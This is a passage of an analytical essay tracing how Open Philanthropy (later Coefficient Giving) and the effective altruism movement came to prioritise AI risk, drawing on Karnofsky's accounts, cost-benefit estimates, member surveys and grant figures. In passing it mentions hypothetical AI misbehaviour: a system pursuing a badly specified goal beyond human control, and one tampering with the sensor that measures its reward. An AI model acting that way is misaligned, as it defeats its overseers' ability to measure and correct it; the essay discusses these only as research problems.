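A phone call and a series of emails from May 2011 support this (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky was discussing the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. Karnofsky suggested that a very capable AI could predict the results of different actions and report them. Tallinn replied that this would be unstable, because somebody could connect a simple program that acted on the answers. Karnofsky answered that such an AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but does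 not drive the car. Tallinn put the chance of "us dying" in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease looking for a cure. Karnofsky doubted that people who knew so little about the danger could do anything useful about it. They disagreed about how likely the danger was and whether anyone could yet reduce it, and Tallinn's case did not depend on counting future generations.

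One of the objections Karnofsky published in 2012 was to an argument he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that its goal was so important that even a minute chance of success would make it the best charity. He still did not accept this argument when he changed his mind. MIRI itself also opposed such reasoning. As he got to know the main people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, he found that they generally expected to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 percent, or at least 10 percent.

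Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have particular reasons for dismissing it. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that he guessed useful work was being left undone and that, if so, he hoped to make AI a priority. He was therefore already changing his mind when *Superintelligence* came out the following month.

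Karnofsky nevertheless says that his most dramatic update came from the publication and reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, so he learned more from how people responded to it. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own distinction between tools and agents.

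In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico about the future of AI. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation until then. Reports from the conference persuaded Karnofsky that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter afterwards, but it was broadly worded, and he did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

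Open Philanthropy's reading of the letter in its initial review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is open to criticism because it counts either possible meaning in favour of the cause. If the signatories meant to support work on losing control of AI, it reasoned, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they did not, they had probably not thought about the question much, which was also a reason for concern. The second point has some force, since experts who haven't studied a danger can't offer much reassurance about it. But it means Open Philanthropy was relying less on agreement among experts than on a lack of convincing disagreement.

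Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's old objection. He had thought that tools would be easier to build than agents, and that people would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced systems whose workings were hard to follow. During 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI much sooner. For a while he worried that the cause was no longer neglected, because Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants after the conference. Open Philanthropy helped to fund those grants and asked Dewey to survey the field.

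Karnofsky wrote this account after the decision, when he had good reason to show that he had reached it carefully. The 2011 exchange and the June 2014 post support much of it. His account of his friends' influence is harder to check. Shulman's reasoning had impressed him, and he shared a house with Beckstead, through whom he heard more about other people's views. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, but people often misjudge this kind of influence on themselves.

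### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

In two blog posts in May 2016, Karnofsky explained why AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do this without matching people at everything, for example by greatly speeding up scientific research. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He expected a thorough investigation to confirm that estimate, and was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

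A survey of leading AI researchers had given similar results, but Karnofsky thought they had answered without much thought, and he relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed the main kinds of reasoning that AI still could not reproduce and asked what it would take to solve each. It was not clear that the list was very long, and deep learning might solve many of them. In one image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human. Karnofsky thought that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough.

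He also explained that this was not the kind of argument he had rejected in 2012, because he was relying on a probability he had investigated and not just on his inability to rule something out. A long list of unsolved problems, or lower estimates from his advisers, would have reduced his own estimate. He gave other ambitious technologies lower odds, including a chance of at most 5 percent that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

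The second post, also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applies Open Philanthropy's three tests. Karnofsky rated the importance of AI as extremely high. He thought people might misuse the technology or lose control of a system that pursued a badly specified goal. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, but thought the stakes might still make it a very important consideration. He wrote that AI stood out among causes "given that we are operating in an expected-value framework".

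Karnofsky compared AI with Open Philanthropy's work on United States policy, and argued that the higher stakes more than make up for a 10 percent chance that work on AI will be relevant within 20 years. This is the clearest sign of Bostrom's way of thinking in the decision, but the calculation is much less extreme. The stakes need to be only ten times higher to offset the 10 percent chance alone. Further discounts, for the chance that things go wrong and for how little a funder can do about it, might raise the factor to thousands or more, still far below Bostrom's 10¹⁶. Karnofsky described the stakes mainly by comparison with past revolutions, and did not multiply future lives by a tiny reduction in risk.

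On neglectedness, he noted that few organisations worked on reducing the risks, that most of them had ties to effective altruism, and that they had little contact with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his main doubt, because work on a distant technology could easily be wasted. Shorter timelines made this less likely, and he now knew of technical problems that researchers could start on. One was how to stop a system from tampering with the sensor that measures its reward, which it might not do until it was very capable. He rated tractability as only reasonable, but thought that was enough given how important and neglected the cause was.

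Karnofsky wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus area, but at a lower priority, even if the chance of transformative AI in the next 20 years were negligible. The size of the stakes was apparently enough to put AI on Open Philanthropy's list of focus areas. It moved to the top of that list in 2016 because of the 10 percent estimate and the absence of the expert objections he had expected.

Karnofsky worried that this judgement came from an "echo chamber" of his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community. In the first post he describes the three advisers as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. To get other opinions, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. They were less sceptical than Karnofsky had expected, but most had not thought much about the subject, and a few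 prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined. The conversations were a weak check on the echo chamber because they probably left out the people most likely to disagree.

### The case for people alive today

Carl Shulman, who had helped introduce Karnofsky to "Astronomical Waste", later argued that governments do not need its reasoning. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, he and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, they argue, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minute reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. They propose using the cost-benefit analysis that the United States government applies to road safety.

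They start with Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and add his estimate of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years. Combined, these give a risk of about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that a ten-year programme costing $400 billion would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. For 330 million Americans, the programme would therefore save

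330,000,000 × 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 180,000

lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. Around 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

The weakest number is the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is the authors' judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme is not worthwhile if it cuts risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

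This is a strong argument for governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but a weaker one for putting AI first. Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion of spending, of which at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance and most of the rest to preventing pandemics.

A project that passes a government's test may still not satisfy a donor who wants the cheapest way to save lives anywhere in the world. Cutting a risk of five billion deaths worldwide by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, while 80,000 Hours cites GiveWell's finding that some charities can save a child for $3,000. If the $10 billion for AI achieved the whole reduction alone, the cost would fall to $2,000 per life, and AI spending would save lives more cheaply than the best global health charities, even without counting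 future generations. If it achieved a tenth of the reduction, the cost would be $20,000 per life, and a donor would need another reason to choose AI, such as the value of future lives.

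## What surveys and grant records show about its influence

Few people have explained their interest in AI risk at as much length as Karnofsky, but thousands of effective altruists have answered surveys about their priorities, and several funders have published how much they gave. The surveys and grant records cover far more people than the leaders' own accounts, but in much less detail.

### What drew people into the work

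In late 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 217 people how they had come to do, or consider doing, "longtermist priority work", a category broader than AI safety. The survey was by invitation, and Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers.

The respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them in doing good. Each influence received one point for every respondent it had helped slightly, three for every respondent it had helped, and ten for every respondent it had helped a lot. Respondents could give the highest rating to at most three influences. Hindrances counted as negative points. Open Philanthropy also calculated scores that gave more weight to the respondents whose careers it thought most valuable.

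Bostrom's works and the Future of Humanity Institute scored near the top on several measures. So did 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. The other writers in this group were Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that people in rich countries should give much more to the world's poor. No influence received more than 10 percent of the points.

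An earlier open-ended question asked respondents for the four things that had most increased their positive impact, and answers also included supportive families and medical school. Bostrom's institute ranked fifth in the category of people, organisations, writings and meeting places, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Direct contact with particular people received about 30 percent of the mentions in that category, and writings of all kinds received about 15 percent.

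None of this evidence isolates the influence of the 2013 article. The survey treated all of Bostrom's works as one item, so a reader frightened by *Superintelligence* would have given the same answer as one convinced by the arithmetic of future lives. The questions were about doing good in general, not about why people chose AI over pandemics. The sample also consists mainly of success stories and leaves out most people who read Bostrom and then did something else. Most of the effects the survey captured date from 2015 to 2018, which is too late to explain the views of Beckstead, Shulman or Karnofsky, who helped set the priorities that later arrivals found.

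The survey could also understate Bostrom's influence. Some respondents discovered these ideas through *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose post on superintelligence drew on his work, and 80,000 Hours presents a version of his argument. But when Open Philanthropy asked how people first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, more mentioned a class at school or university than anything Bostrom wrote.

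Academic citations are even weaker evidence that Bostrom's argument helped make AI risk a priority. One economics index lists about 40 works that cite his 2013 article. Their subjects range from asteroids to space tourism, and only a few are about AI.

### Ten years of the Effective Altruism Survey

The Effective Altruism Survey reaches many more people and includes a direct question about causes. The 2014 survey opened in May, two months before *Superintelligence* came out (Hurford, Reese and colleagues, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*). Respondents could support several causes. Gaensbauer (2015), in *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, lists 579 supporters for poverty, 332 for AI risks, 301 for existential risk and 233 for the far future. At least 99 people therefore supported work on AI without choosing the far future. Some of them may have thought that one answer covered both, but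 AI clearly had a following before Bostrom's book appeared. According to the survey's summary, MIRI already received the fourth-largest total of donations from respondents, behind three charities that GiveWell recommended.

Poverty was still well ahead in November 2015, when .impact, the group then running the survey, questioned 2,352 people who considered themselves effective altruists. Thirty-seven percent named poverty as the top priority, while 9.4 percent chose the runner-up, research into which causes to prioritise. The sample was not random, since .impact looked for effective altruists wherever it could find them. One in five had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, so many of them had probably come across AI risk and still put poverty first.

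In the 2019 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 42 percent of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of these, 54 percent, or about 23 percent of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk.

By 2024, AI had tied with global health and poverty for the highest average rating among about 1,850 respondents. Thirty-five percent called AI a top priority, and 30 percent called global health and poverty one. Respondents rated each cause separately and could give more than one the highest rating, so these percentages can overlap.

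Since 2022 the survey has also included questions about ideas close to the premises of Bostrom's argument. That year 46 percent of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. People who agree tend to rate AI higher and global poverty lower. The same is true of people who are comfortable with projects that have a low probability of success but a high impact, and of people who are roughly risk-neutral, meaning that they would accept a greater chance of achieving nothing for a higher expected value. In 2022 these three views and the belief that most future value lies in digital minds together accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how strongly people preferred longtermist causes to those that help people sooner.

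This is the best survey evidence that people who share Bostrom's way of thinking tend to support AI work, but it does not establish which came first. Some may have accepted longtermism and then concluded that AI matters most, while others may have started to worry about AI and picked up the philosophy from people who work on it. The movement's most active members are more likely both to hold these views and to rate AI highly, so part of the link may come from spending time with other members.

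Bostrom's argument applies to pandemics and nuclear war as much as to AI, yet people who accept its premises rate biosecurity and nuclear security only slightly higher than other people do, if at all. That is harder to explain if his argument is the main influence on people's priorities. One possible explanation is that the case for preventing pandemics is obvious without any philosophy, while AI risk has long seemed speculative. In 2024, people who rated AI highly were also more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

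Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with longtermism slipped by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating went up. An invented example shows how this can happen even if longtermists always rate AI higher than everyone else. Suppose that half of the respondents are longtermists, who give AI 4.5 out of 5, and the other half give it 3. The average is 3.75. Two years later only 45 percent are longtermists, but everybody's rating has risen by 0.3. The average is now

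0.45 × 4.8 + 0.55 × 3.3 = 3.975.

Longtermists still rate AI 1.5 points higher than other respondents do, but the increase in AI's rating has come from something other than longtermism. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, just as ChatGPT came out, and AI made very visible progress in the two years before the next survey.

The rise in AI's rating since 2022 is therefore unlikely to be due to longtermism spreading, though longtermism might still explain much of why the rating was already as high as it was. The change in agreement is also tiny, and different people may have answered each survey.

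One reader of the 2024 results objected that many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within ten years, so they don't need to appeal to future generations to justify working on it. The survey's analysts replied that people who rate AI highly would give a much larger share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about people alive today could also have chosen it.

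### Public causes and inner ones

Surveys consistently find that the movement's active members give AI risk higher priority than casual members do. In 2022, highly engaged respondents ranked AI risk as the top cause, while less engaged respondents ranked global poverty first. Rethink Priorities found a similar difference in 2018 between members of the movement's online forum and other respondents.

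Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement's leaders produced this gap on purpose. She spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts. In her account, effective altruists presented the movement to newcomers and journalists as a campaign against global poverty, while its core had cared from the beginning about AI, existential risk and transhumanism. Vague phrases such as "doing good" let both projects use the same name. Impartiality, for example, meant caring about poor people far away in one project and about people in the distant future in the other. CEA described outreach as a funnel, and Gleiberman puts poverty at its wide end and AI near the bottom.

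Some of Gleiberman's evidence is hard to dismiss. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group, wrote in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. If Gleiberman is right about the founders, Bostrom influenced effective altruism more than its public history suggests, though the 2013 article was less important because the founders had known its main ideas for years.

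The survey results fit Gleiberman's funnel, but they also fit other explanations. People may have heard the arguments and found them convincing. Or those who cared most about malaria may have left as the movement changed, which would raise AI's average rating among the remaining members without changing anyone's mind. Highly engaged members also give animal welfare higher ratings, which one would not expect if the funnel led to AI. Gleiberman accepts that longtermists sincerely believe they are doing good. The interest in AI was also fairly open by 2016, when 80,000 Hours began publicly ranking it first.

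Members of the movement reply that effective altruism is a method for choosing causes, and that people with different assumptions will reach different answers. Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024, wrote that year that the organisation would promote principles such as impartiality ahead of any cause. He acknowledged that when CEA does favour a cause, it is usually AI safety, and that most of its money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with catastrophic risks. At the main conferences in 2023, 64 percent of the main-stage content about particular causes concerned existential risk. Robinson also worried that surveys of the movement's leaders could become self-reinforcing if organisers used the results to decide whom to invite next time.

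In *Mistakes we've made*, the Centre for Effective Altruism admits that some projects it presented as representing the whole movement in fact favoured its own views. Its 2018 handbook gave far more space to AI than to any other cause. From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, then the most popular cause among members. This supports Gleiberman's claim that the leadership had different priorities from the membership. It also counts against her claim that outreach kept the leadership's priorities in the background, since the reading list was on the homepage, where newcomers would see it.

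Robinson used to regard AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his principles, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He presents this as a story about open-minded discussion, but Gleiberman would probably see it as an example of the funnel she describes.

### Where the money went

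Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, a few months after *Superintelligence* was published. The book plausibly influenced him, but the date and amount of the gift do not show what persuaded him.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety the same year. Alexander Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists took the risks seriously then, and that the money went mainly to training programmes and young research centres. In 2019, for example, the funder gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which now trains about 100 AI safety researchers at a time.

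Recent commitments are far larger. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The totals in Berger's letter differ in scope. The rise from $46 million to $157 million is for technical safety research only, and the "over $1 billion" for 2025 covers all of the funder's causes, including global health and farm animals.

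The head of AI safety and biosecurity grants, who wrote the 2026 announcement, argues that the danger is near because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and the world is not ready. The announcement cites evidence such as rapid progress in AI, software agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies. The other main reason is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire before they can use the money well. The announcement does not mention future generations.

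That omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a case for expanding an established programme need not repeat the reasons for having it. But the value of the far future did not double between 2024 and 2025, so it can hardly explain why the AI budget did. Spending on biosecurity grew at a similar rate, from $30 million to $65 million, but the AI budget remained more than five times as large, a difference Bostrom's argument cannot explain.

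Berger's change of mind also had little to do with the far future. He worked mainly on global health for most of his time at the organisation, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, but it did not. As late as March 2026, he wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

The table compares Coefficient Giving with other large funders of AI safety. The amounts are rough estimates in millions of dollars, based on public grant lists and funders' statements. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is higher than $351 million because it includes all the public grants from two of its funds.

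| Funder | Background | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's money | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's money | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |

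Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the 2025 total, so the size of the field depended heavily on one couple's fortune and the judgement of the staff who direct it. Without Coefficient, the other five funders would still have given about $135 million. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 57 percent in 2026, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity.

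Some of the other funders are not independent judges of the risk. Vollmer co-founded Macroscopic, and Longview also grew out of effective altruism. Tallinn is a more independent judge, because he was already giving to Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, when Karnofsky was still unconvinced.

The grant records and the 2020 survey are not fully independent evidence, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of CEA and Bostrom's institute, two of the influences that the survey's respondents rated most highly. Its grants had helped determine which organisations were there to influence them.
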